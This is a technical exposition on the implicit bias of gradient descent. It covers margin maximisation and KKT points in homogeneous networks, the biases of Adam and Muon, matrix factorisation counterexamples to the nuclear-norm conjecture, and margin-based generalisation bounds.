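The proof follows a smoothed version of the margin, which replaces the smallest score with log(1/L). For the exponential loss L = Σe^(−uᵢ), log(1/L) is never above the smallest score and at most log n below it, where n is the number of examples. When both are divided by ‖θ‖^D, the difference between them shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

Now split the motion of the weights into an outward part along θ, with speed r, and a sideways part, with speed s. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate r² + s². Homogeneity implies that θ·∇uᵢ = D uᵢ, so the outward speed satisfies

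‖θ‖ r = D Σ uᵢe^(−uᵢ) ≥ D L log(1/L),

because every uᵢ is at least log(1/L). The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/L) − D log‖θ‖. It changes at the rate

(r² + s²)/(L log(1/L)) − D r/‖θ‖ ≥ D s²/(r‖θ‖).

The smoothed margin therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. But it can't rise without limit, because the scores of a network with weights of length one are bounded. So however long training has run, there are later moments when the weights move almost straight outwards. At those moments the gradient is nearly parallel to the weights, which is the main KKT condition in approximate form.

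The argument leaves open whether the direction of the weights settles, since it could keep drifting from one KKT point to another. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this can't happen in homogeneous networks made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Such networks belong to a class of functions that can't oscillate endlessly. They used this to show that the path traced by the direction has finite length, so the classifier settles even though its weights keep growing. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the margins of individual images also settled for DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections.

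### What a KKT point is

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show what the KKT conditions require and what they miss. Let

f(x) = a²x₁ + b²x₂,

and take a single training example, x = (1, 2), with label +1. The problem is to minimise ½(a² + b²) subject to a² + 2b² ≥ 1.

At a KKT point, every score is at least 1, and the weights are a combination of the gradients of the scores:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ∇uᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless uᵢ = 1.

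Only the examples with the smallest score contribute, as with the support vectors of a linear classifier. In the two-weight network, the condition becomes (a, b) = λ(2a, 4b). If a isn't zero, then λ = ½ and b must be zero. If b isn't zero, then λ = ¼ and a must be zero. Apart from changes of sign, this leaves (1, 0), with squared length 1, and (0, 0.71), with squared length ½.

The point (1, 0) isn't even a local optimum. Changing the weights to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the score at exactly 1 and reduces the squared length to 1 − ε/2, however small ε is. The KKT conditions don't rule the point out because they involve only first-order changes, and near b = 0 the score depends on b².

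If b starts at zero, its gradient is also zero, so gradient flow still ends up in the direction (1, 0). *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses this data point as a counterexample for a two-layer diagonal network. Both layers start at (1, 0) and stay equal, so their four weights behave like the two here. The resulting classifier uses only x₁, while the optimal one uses only x₂, so they give the new input (3, −2) opposite labels.

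A start with b at exactly zero is unlikely. Under gradient flow b grows in proportion to a², so from any other start b eventually dominates and the limit is the true optimum. But this can take a very long time. Starting from (1, 0.1), the network classifies (3, −2) differently from the optimal classifier until the exponential loss has fallen to about 10⁻²⁶⁰.

Lyu and Li also describe KKT points in terms of features. If the network is smooth, its final weights give the maximum-margin linear classifier for the features ∇f(x), where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights at their final values. This explanation is circular because training also determines the features.

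### When the limit is an optimum

A ReLU network can miss the optimum from a much less special start. Vardi and colleagues take the inputs (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden neurons. Suppose one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the other starts active on neither. The inactive neuron has no gradient and never changes, so the active neuron must classify both points. Because the points lie in nearly opposite directions, its best weight vector points straight up between them, and the network needs a squared norm of 8 to bring both scores to 1. Two neurons that each handled one point would need only about 3.9.

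If the weights are drawn at random with no preferred direction, one neuron or the other gets stuck with both points in about 0.6% of starts. This probability is small, but the failure doesn't require anything to be exactly zero. We can make the wasted norm as large as we like by moving the two points closer to opposite directions. A wide network is much less likely to fail in this way, since some of its neurons will almost certainly start active on just one point.

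Vardi and colleagues worked out what the KKT theorem guarantees for various architectures.

| Network | Guarantee for the limit |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden neuron whose incoming weights all vanish | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, every hidden neuron has non-zero input on every training example | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
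| ReLU, two layers, fully connected, no further conditions | May not be a local optimum |
| Linear or ReLU, two layers, convolutional | May not be a local optimum |
| Linear or ReLU, diagonal, three or more layers | May not be a local optimum |

Symmetry causes the failure in the deep diagonal case. If x = (1, 1) and all the weights start out equal, they stay equal, so the two coefficients are also equal. In a three-layer network, the coefficients (½, ½) need a squared norm of 3.78, the largest for any split of a total of 1 between the two inputs, while (1, 0) needs only 3.

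In linear networks, each layer of the limit is still globally optimal given the other layers, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once. Most of the counterexamples use specially chosen starting weights. Except in the two-neuron ReLU case, Vardi and colleagues don't estimate how often random starting weights lead to such failures.

### The same margin problem, different functions

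Even at a global optimum, the margin is defined in terms of the network's parameters. The network then computes the function with the smallest representation cost among those whose scores are all at least 1, but this cost depends on the architecture. Linear networks show how much the architecture can matter, because fully connected, diagonal and convolutional ones all represent exactly the same functions, the linear functions β·x.

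Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, found that gradient descent on a fully connected linear network with one output leads to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier at any depth. A linear convolutional network is instead biased towards classifiers that use few frequencies. Convolving two signals multiplies their Fourier coefficients, so the network acts like a diagonal network whose inputs are the Fourier coefficients of the original input. For the single example x = (1, 2) with label +1, the optimal two-layer fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks give three different classifiers.

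| Linear network with two layers | Quantity it minimises | Direction of β |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean norm of β | (1, 2) |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute coefficients | (0, 1) |
| Convolutional | Sum of absolute Fourier coefficients | (1, 1) |

With two inputs, the Fourier coefficients are proportional to β₁ + β₂ and β₁ − β₂, so (1, 1) has a single frequency. Gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent gave these same directions for a plain linear classifier. In this example, changing the architecture has the same effect as changing the optimiser.

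With D layers, the diagonal and convolutional networks penalise the sum of the absolute values raised to the power 2/D, so deeper networks favour sparser solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Their convolutional filters are as wide as the input, and they note that the narrower filters used in practice can change the bias.

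For nonlinear networks, the most interesting quantity in function space is the distance from each training point to the boundary between the classes. Lyu and Li note that in a fully connected ReLU network this distance is at least as large as the margin. Increasing the margin therefore raises a lower bound on the distance, but not necessarily the distance itself. Researchers have found settings where gradient flow reaches a KKT point whose boundary is closer to the data than necessary.

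### Biases, skip connections and smooth activations

Few practical networks are exactly homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to nearly homogeneous networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Exact homogeneity means that θ·∇f = D f. In a nearly homogeneous network, the two sides may differ by at most a polynomial in ‖θ‖ of degree D − 1. The output must also grow no faster than ‖θ‖^D, and its gradient no faster than ‖θ‖^(D−1).

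For example, the network f(x) = w₁w₂x + w₁x has a skip connection around its second layer. With D = 2, the two sides differ by w₁x, which grows in proportion to the weights, while w₁w₂x grows in proportion to their square. For large weights only w₁w₂x matters. In general, Cai and colleagues define the homogenised network

f_H(x) = the limit of f(x; rθ)/r^D as r goes to infinity,

and show that training converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem for f_H.

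The definition allows biases, skip connections, max-pooling and common smooth activations such as GELU and Softplus. It covers the image classifier VGG, and also ResNet and DenseNet if they are used without batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of neurons during training. Normalisation layers and softmax attention are excluded because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. This rules out standard transformers, which use both.

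The training loss must fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. Cai and colleagues show that weights meeting this threshold exist whenever the homogenised network can separate the data, but their proof that training reaches it covers only a small two-layer example. The KKT part of the theorem also requires a continuously differentiable network, so for ReLU networks they prove only that the margin grows and the direction converges.

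For sufficiently smooth networks, the results hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size η, provided the loss has become small enough compared with 1/η. The curvature is then below the limit of 2/η, because the curvature of an exponential loss shrinks with the loss.

The homogenised version of a residual network has no skip connections, because the weights of each block grow until the block's output far exceeds the contribution of the fixed skip connection. Practical residual networks depend on their skip connections, so they are presumably still far from this limit when training stops.

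### Adam and Muon

People usually train large models with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, and its update is this average with all the non-zero singular values set to 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that both lead to KKT points of the margin problem, with a different norm in place of ‖θ‖. For Adam, the norm is the largest absolute value of any weight, as for sign descent. For Muon, it is the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Programmers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The norm is then the larger of Muon's norm for the matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's step size to Muon's, and Adam's norm for the remaining weights.

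The proof requires a continuously differentiable homogeneous network, so it covers the square of ReLU but not ReLU itself. The step size must shrink faster than t^(1/D − 1), or 1/√t for two layers, but slowly enough that its sum diverges. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights converge in direction. They leave out ε, the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

The prediction was tested on two-layer networks trained to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. Adam did well in the norm given by the largest weight, but sign descent with momentum did better. The pattern also held for networks with ordinary ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

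The condition on the step size is essential. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that Adam behaves differently when the step size is proportional to t^α with α above 1/D − ½. For networks with more than two layers, this includes a constant step size. With these step sizes in a deep linear network, no convex regulariser other than a constant describes the limit for every dataset and starting point, so Adam doesn't maximise the margin in any fixed norm.

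The cause is the running average of squared gradients that Adam divides by. This average forgets old gradients at a fixed exponential rate. When the step size stays large, the gradients shrink so quickly that early ones continue to dominate the average, and the proportions between its entries stop changing. Each weight keeps its own fixed multiplier from then on, much as in AdaGrad. The weights end up at a KKT point for

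minimise ½ Σⱼ √ωⱼ θⱼ² subject to uᵢ ≥ 1 for every i,

where ωⱼ depends on the gradients that weight j has had during training. The ωⱼ differ from run to run, so each run has a margin problem of its own, which nobody can write down in advance.

For values of α from 1/D − 1 to 1/D − ½, Gronich and Vardi recover the largest-weight margin only by assuming that the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries. When they trained three-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, the largest-weight margin was highest when the step size shrank fastest and lowest when it shrank slowest or stayed constant. The ordering was the same when they restored ε to its usual value of 10⁻⁸, even though ε eventually makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. Adam's bias therefore depends on the schedule, on ε and on how long training continues.

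### How long it takes

All these theorems describe training that continues long after the network classifies every example correctly. Lyu and Li show that under gradient flow the length of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/D). Doubling it in a three-layer network requires log t to grow eightfold, for example from t = 10³ to t = 10²⁴. In their MNIST experiment, the margin of a convolutional network was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

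Slow growth of the weights doesn't by itself prove that the boundary moves slowly, because in a nonlinear network the biases might shift it quickly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, settled the question for a very small network,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

trained on x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The margin problem has a single KKT direction, and its boundary lies at 0, halfway between the points. Once each neuron is active on only one of the points, the boundary is at

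(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like log t, so for almost every start the boundary's distance from the best position shrinks only like 1/log t. If the biases start at zero, as they usually do, the boundary is in the best position as soon as the weights have the right signs. Training then pushes it away before bringing it back at the same 1/log t rate.

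In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more, and getting within 0.01 of the best position then takes more than 10⁴³ steps. By the same formula, though, half of the successful runs are within about 0.035 of that position after a million steps of size 0.05. In reasonable time, then, training can bring this network close to the limit but not arbitrarily close.

After a finite run, the weights can realistically be expected to point towards an approximate KKT point, which satisfies the KKT conditions up to errors that vanish as training continues. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes trained networks this way. The size of these errors after a given number of steps depends on the network and the data.

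### Which KKT point?

The theorem also doesn't determine which KKT point training reaches when there are several. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied this in a simplified classifier with many classes. The classifier applies a product of several weight matrices to a separate vector of adjustable features for each training example, rather than to features computed by earlier layers. In practical networks, the features of each class often gather around a single point, with the points for different classes spread as evenly as possible, an arrangement called neural collapse.

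With one weight matrix, neural collapse is the only optimum of the margin problem. With three or more matrices and at least four classes, it is still a local optimum, but lower-rank arrangements have a larger margin. Depth favours low rank here for the same reason as it does under weight decay.

Gradient flow can end at neural collapse or at a solution of lower rank, and the same margin theorem covers both. When Garrod and colleagues trained the model on ten classes, the rank of the solution fell as they added layers. Greater width favours neural collapse, because the random starting weights in a wide network steer early training towards it.

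Garrod and colleagues suspect that the low-rank solutions predict less well on new data, because their margin comes from larger outputs and the angles between classes are smaller. If so, a network that stops at the inferior local optimum would classify new data better. Their model can't be used to test this, because it assigns features only to individual training examples and can't process a new input.

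## When does no fixed regulariser describe training?

The least-norm theorem for linear regression uses the same regulariser, ‖w‖, for every dataset, so you can write it down before seeing the data and use it to work out where training will end. Models whose coefficients follow mirror flow also have a fixed regulariser for each choice of starting weights, and *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) extends that theory to training with an explicit penalty. For some other models, including a single ReLU neuron, mathematicians have proved that no fixed regulariser exists.

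### One ReLU neuron

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies gradient flow from w = 0 for a model that computes max(0, w·x). If a strictly increasing function replaces the ReLU, each answer yᵢ determines w·xᵢ. The argument for linear regression then applies, so if training reaches a perfect fit, it ends at the w with the smallest norm among all those that fit perfectly.

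This argument fails for the ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs. An output of zero requires only that w·xᵢ is zero or less, and once that holds, the example stops contributing to the gradient.

Vardi and Shamir's dataset has three points, and the number γ in the last one can vary.

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two points fix w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. For any positive γ, the last point requires w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0, so w₃ can be anything up to 1. The set of perfect fits is therefore the same for every positive γ, and (5, −1, 0) has the least norm among them, but the fit that training reaches depends on γ.

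| γ | Final value of w₃ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

The difference arises because w₂ rises early in training, although it has to end at −1. At w = 0, the first two points push the weights in the direction 16(3, −1, 0) + 18(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0). When γ = 0, w₂ climbs to about 0.42 before it falls. When γ is positive, the rise in w₂ makes the neuron's output on the last input positive, and training corrects the error by lowering w₂ and w₃ together. Once w₂ has fallen far enough to bring w₂ + w₃ down to zero, the last point stops contributing to the gradient, and w₃ can no longer change because the other two inputs have a zero in that position. A larger γ makes the correction stronger and leaves w₃ lower.

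### Why the regulariser must be constant

Suppose that gradient flow from zero always ends at a perfect fit that minimises some function R of the weights. The datasets with γ = 1 and γ = 5 have the same perfect fits, but training ends at a different one for each, so R must take the same minimum value at both endpoints. The least-norm fit must also have this value, because training ends there when γ = 0 and every perfect fit for positive γ is also one for γ = 0.

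So R has the same value at w = (5, −1, 0) and at w + v, where v = (0, 0, −0.04) is perpendicular to w, and it is no smaller at any point farther out in the direction of v. Rotating all the inputs rotates the whole path of training, and multiplying the answers by a constant scales it. The same is therefore true for every non-zero w and every perpendicular v whose length is the same small fraction of w's length.

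This forces R to be constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0. Short perpendicular steps from two nearby weight vectors of equal length can lead to the same point, so R is equal at both vectors. A chain of such steps connects any two vectors of the same length, so R can depend only on length. Each perpendicular step also makes the vector slightly longer without changing R, so R takes the same value at a series of ever greater lengths. R never decreases as length increases, so it must also have that value at every length in between.

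The theorem holds for three or more inputs. It assumes that training starts at exactly zero and, by convention, that the ReLU has a positive slope there, since otherwise the weights would never move. It applies to squared loss and to a regulariser that must be exactly right for every dataset that training fits perfectly. In the three-point example, the least-norm rule fails only slightly. Even for γ = 5, the norm of the final weights is less than 0.1% above the smallest possible.

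Vardi and Shamir extend the result to a network with one hidden neuron, v·max(0, w·x), where training adjusts both w and the output weight v. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so if the weights start near zero, the two layers stay balanced, with ‖w‖ close to |v|. A regulariser can capture this, for instance by being 0 for balanced weights and 1 for all others. They show that it can't capture anything more, because any valid R must be constant on balanced weights, again except at zero. Balance alone doesn't rule out any function, since rescaling the two layers can balance any such network without changing its output.

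Part of that argument depends on the final w₃ for γ = 5 staying negative as the starting value of v approaches zero. Vardi and Shamir checked this experimentally for starting values from 1 down to 0.00001 but did not prove it. If it holds, a fixed regulariser for all two-layer ReLU networks can't be a norm or a measure of sparsity, because it would also have to work for a single hidden neuron.

### Right to within a factor of two

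Vardi and Shamir also prove that the Euclidean norm approximately describes training for the single neuron. If training starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, the norm of the final weights is at most twice the smallest norm among all weights that fit the data perfectly.

The proof tracks the distance between the current weights w and any weights w* that fit the data perfectly. Because the ReLU never decreases, the neuron's error on an example is either zero or has the same sign as w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ, so no example can push w away from w*. The weights start at distance ‖w*‖ from w* and can't end farther away, so by the triangle inequality ‖w‖ is at most 2‖w*‖.

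An approximate regulariser of this kind is good enough for theorems that bound the test error using the size of the weights, but much less useful for predicting what the neuron has learned. For the single training example x = (1, 2) with y = 5, the least-norm weights predict 1 at the new input (1, 0). Across all fits with at most twice that norm, the prediction ranges from 0 to about 4.46.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

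Matrix factorisation was the main test case for fixed regularisers before these results. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, such as the ratings viewers would give films they haven't seen. Writing the matrix as a product of two others and training the entries of both is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. If the factors are large enough, their product can be any matrix, so the model doesn't restrict the missing entries.

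Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent from small starting weights can fill in a matrix well even when the measurements don't determine it. In one experiment, it recovered a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries. They conjectured that, in the limit of infinitely small steps and starting weights, training finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

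In the symmetric version, where the matrix is UUᵀ, the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries of U. The conjecture then means that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, as it does in linear regression.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurements that commute, where the model reduces to a diagonal network in a suitable basis and the regulariser follows from mirror flow. Few matrix completion problems meet this condition, because the measurements of two entries in the same row don't commute. To test the conjecture more widely, they generated 150,000 small problems, each with four known entries of a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, and discarded those without a valid solution. With small starting weights, the nuclear norm was close to the minimum in most cases, and the largest deviations were small enough to be numerical error.

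They also tried a set of about 100,000 film ratings.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the matrix itself never changes the missing entries, because they don't affect the loss. Gradient descent on its factors brought the nuclear norm most of the way down to its minimum. But the factorised model predicted slightly better than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, so the norm can't fully explain how well the model did on this dataset.

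*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the theorem for commuting measurements to any number of layers. In its experiments, however, deeper factorisations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. The nuclear norm is the same at every depth, so it can't explain this improvement. The paper conjectured that no norm describes training in general.

### Four entries, three of them known

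Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a counterexample using a 2 × 2 matrix. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry a is missing. The nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(a² + 4), which is smallest at a = 0. Other norms may be smallest at a different value of a, but every norm grows without limit as |a| does.

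The distance to the nearest matrix of rank 1 behaves in the opposite way. The determinant is −1 whatever a is, so every completion has rank 2, and the product of its two singular values is always 1. The smaller singular value, which equals this distance, therefore shrinks as the larger one grows.

| Missing entry a | Nuclear norm | Distance to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.62 |
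| 10 | 10.2 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 0.010 |

Razin and Cohen prove that training can drive a towards infinity. They study gradient flow from balanced starting weights, for any number of layers from two upwards. During such training, the singular values of the product can approach zero but never reach it, so the determinant keeps its sign. If it starts out positive, then at every moment

a × (bottom-right entry) > (product of the off-diagonal entries).

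As training fits the data, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so a has to become very large. Once the loss falls to 0.00005, every known entry is within 0.01 of its target and a is at least 98. As the loss approaches zero, every norm of the matrix grows to infinity and its distance to rank 1 shrinks to zero.

For the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero, but only for the case of two layers that start from a multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments, the missing entry also grew with more layers, and more strongly than with two.

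The counterexample also works with a finite matrix. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has a = 0.01 and a norm of 2, but training with a positive determinant can't end below a = 100. We can make the gap as large as we like, for any chosen norm, by moving the bottom-right entry closer to zero.

Razin and Cohen suggest that training minimises rank rather than a norm. They found a similar preference for low rank in experiments with tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), using models that correspond to a type of nonlinear network.

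The nuclear-norm conjecture applies only when training has a finite limit and the starting weights meet certain other conditions, so the 2 × 2 example doesn't strictly refute it. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) found a counterexample that meets these conditions. In their symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, the entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and those in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400, and it predicts 1 for the unknown entry in row 2, column 4. Training from vanishingly small weights finds a fit of rank 1 with a norm of 20,002, which predicts 10,000 for that entry.

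### A procedure in place of an objective

Li and colleagues use a simpler algorithm, which they call greedy low-rank learning, to describe training. It starts with a matrix of rank 1 and runs gradient descent until the loss stops falling. If the result is a global minimum, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it allows the rank to rise by one, adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent again.

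Ordinary training behaves like this procedure because of how small weights grow. Near zero, the loss is almost linear in the matrix, and each component grows exponentially at its own rate. If the starting weights are small enough, the fastest-growing component is much larger than the rest by the time it is large enough to affect the loss.

Suppose every entry of the target is known, the target is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and the product starts at 10⁻⁶ times the identity. At time 5, the product's diagonal entries are about 1.99 and 0.02, so it is nearly rank 1. The second entry doesn't get close to 1 until about time 9. When many entries of the target are missing, the first few components may fit all the known entries before the others grow, in which case the others never do.

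Li and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the path of gradient flow approaches the path of the greedy algorithm throughout the first phase. The result requires one direction to grow faster than all the others and the starting weights to have some component along it. If the first phase ends at a global minimum, as in the 4 × 4 example, the two methods give the same solution. The proof for later phases requires further technical assumptions about how the path approaches each intermediate matrix. In an experiment with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and 30% of the entries known, the two paths moved closer together as the starting weights became smaller.

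Depth makes the match easier to reach. Suppose two components grow in proportion to 1 and 0.9 and both start at 10⁻⁶. If the loss stays nearly linear, then when the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one is at about 0.25 in a two-layer model but below 0.001 in a three-layer model. Li and colleagues prove the deep version only for early training and for starting weights proportional to the identity.

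The equivalence to the greedy algorithm doesn't mean that training minimises rank. Finding the fit of lowest rank is computationally hard in the worst case, and the greedy algorithm can miss it by choosing a poor matrix of rank 1 and then adding components to correct it. Very deep networks with weight decay also tend towards low rank, but there the rank appears in an explicit objective. When training is described only by a procedure, we can't compute from two fits alone which one it will reach, so we have to follow the steps on the data in question.

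The greedy description is still more informative than running the training. Li and colleagues used it to construct the 4 × 4 counterexample and to prove where training would end.

### Convex problems

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, found similar failures in convex problems, where every local minimum is global. The failures therefore don't require the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. The paper studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses one training example per step and outputs the average of the weights over all steps. A classical proof shows that SGD generalises in this setting, because after T examples its expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. An arbitrary minimiser of the training loss has no such guarantee, so an implicit regulariser seems a plausible explanation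 of SGD's success.

If SGD has an implicit regulariser r, then any weights with a lower r than SGD's output should have a higher training loss. Dauber and colleagues show that every fixed r, apart from degenerate ones such as a constant, fails this test on some problem.

Their basic example has two weights. The loss is zero on the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0 and rises away from it like a skewed squared distance, so the direction of steepest descent from the origin points up and to the right. The nearest minimum to the origin is (0, 1), but gradient descent from the origin with very small steps drifts to the right and ends on the half-line at about (0.19, 1). On the simpler loss ½(w₂ − 1)², it goes straight up to (0, 1).

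Both endpoints minimise both losses, so r must be equal at the two points and cannot be lower anywhere between them. This rules out every strongly convex regulariser, including the squared norm, because a strongly convex function with equal values at two points is lower between them. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to other regularisers by rotating the problem and moving the ends of the half-line.

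A more flexible theory might let the regulariser depend on the source of the data but not on the particular sample. Dauber and colleagues rule out strongly convex regularisers of this kind too. In their construction, each example affects only one pair of weights and moves it to one of two places at random. The loss is the same at both places, so a pair that comes up only once stays where it lands. With many pairs, two samples from the same source lead SGD to solutions that are far apart but fit both samples equally well. A strongly convex regulariser has a single minimum among these solutions, so it can't be used to predict which one SGD will reach.

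Dauber and colleagues' last theorem covers every regulariser r, including those tailored to the source of the data. If r explained generalisation, any weights that do at least as well as SGD's output on both the training loss and r should also generalise. They construct a source for which, whatever r is, SGD has at least a 1/10 chance of receiving a sample where the set of such weights is so large that an unlucky choice from it could overfit on some convex problem.

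The problem on which the unlucky choice overfits can differ from the one SGD was solving. Dauber and colleagues acknowledge that every member of the set may generalise on the original problem. They use the stricter test because they want to explain the success by the regulariser without relying on other facts about the problem. The theorem also requires roughly as many weights as examples. When examples far outnumber weights, limiting the size of the weights is enough to guarantee generalisation.

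Razin and Cohen object that these problems are carefully crafted. In their view, implicit regularisation comes from an optimiser combined with a particular model, so nobody should expect one regulariser to work for every convex loss. This is a fair reply to the results about fixed regularisers, but the ReLU neuron shows that considering only one standard model doesn't always help.

### Regularisers that depend on the data

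Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not rule out a regulariser that changes with the training data. But if we allow any dependence on the data, such a regulariser always exists. As they point out, we can define R to be 0 at the weights that training returns for the given dataset and 1 everywhere else. Training then minimises R, whatever the algorithm and however badly the trained network generalises. We have to run the training before we can evaluate this R, so it adds nothing to what we already know.

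A regulariser that depends only on the weights and the training inputs, not the answers, can still be as empty as the first one. If the weights w fit the data perfectly, the model's outputs on the training inputs are the answers, so we can reconstruct the answers from w and the inputs. We can then set R to 0 if training on the reconstructed answers would return w, and to 1 otherwise.

Even a regulariser that depends only on the weights can explain almost nothing about training. Dauber and colleagues give the example of a function that is 1 on a scattered set of points that SGD never reaches and 0 everywhere else. They exclude this function by requiring any regulariser that penalises a point to penalise nearby points too.

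A claim that training implicitly minimises a regulariser has content only if it limits the regulariser's form before anyone looks at where training ends. For example, the exact quadratic penalty for early stopping in linear regression depends on the training inputs, but the same formula has to work for every possible set of target values, so a single dataset could refute it.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* shows that a flexible regulariser can reproduce the result of training even when it is the wrong one. The method chooses a family of regularisers in advance and looks for the member whose gradient cancels the training loss gradient at the final weights. For early stopping in a linear model with ten weights, the exact penalty has 55 free numbers, but one training run gives only ten equations. Retraining with a simpler penalty, which has one number per weight, reproduced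 the early-stopped weights exactly, even though that penalty didn't match the theory. This is weak evidence for the simpler penalty, because ten adjustable numbers can match almost any ten weights. Combining ten runs on different datasets recovered the correct penalty.

A family of regularisers with only one free parameter is much easier to refute. The same paper tested whether dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, acts like a ridge penalty in networks that classify handwritten digits. The best-fitting penalty accounted for only a small part of the gradient, and networks retrained with it in place of dropout didn't match the originals' test performance.

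## Does knowing the equivalent problem bound the error on new data?

Knowing the equivalent problem bounds the error on new data only when combined with a theorem about how far test error can exceed training error. Such theorems usually cover a whole set of functions, and smaller sets give tighter bounds. The equivalent problem can help by showing that the trained network belongs to a small set, such as the classifiers with a large margin.

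### A margin bound for linear classifiers

Consider all linear classifiers whose weights w have length 1, and suppose that no input is longer than B. Fix a margin γ and a small probability δ before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples, every one of these classifiers satisfies

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with y(w·x) below γ) + 2B/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

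The test error is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the same source. An example's distance from the boundary is y(w·x), which is negative if the classifier gets the example wrong. The middle term accounts for choosing w after seeing the data, and the last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

The bound combines a general theorem, which Zhang (2025) states in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, with a standard estimate of how well linear classifiers can fit noise. We give each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ and look for the w that agrees best with the signs. The best w points along Σσᵢxᵢ, and its average agreement over the inputs is ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖/n. The expected value of this agreement over the random signs is called the Rademacher complexity. It is at most B/√n, because the cross terms in ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖² cancel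 on average and leave at most nB². Zhang compares the random signs to a random split of the data into training and test halves. The complexity then measures how much a classifier's results could differ between the two halves in the worst case.

For a classifier that gives every training example a margin of 0.1, with inputs of length 1 and δ = 0.05, the full bound is 2.1 for 100 examples. This is vacuous because no error probability exceeds 1. The leading term is proportional to B/(γ√n), so it shrinks by a factor of 10 when the number of examples grows by a factor of 100. The full bound is 0.21 for 10,000 examples and reaches 0.01 at about 4.5 million.

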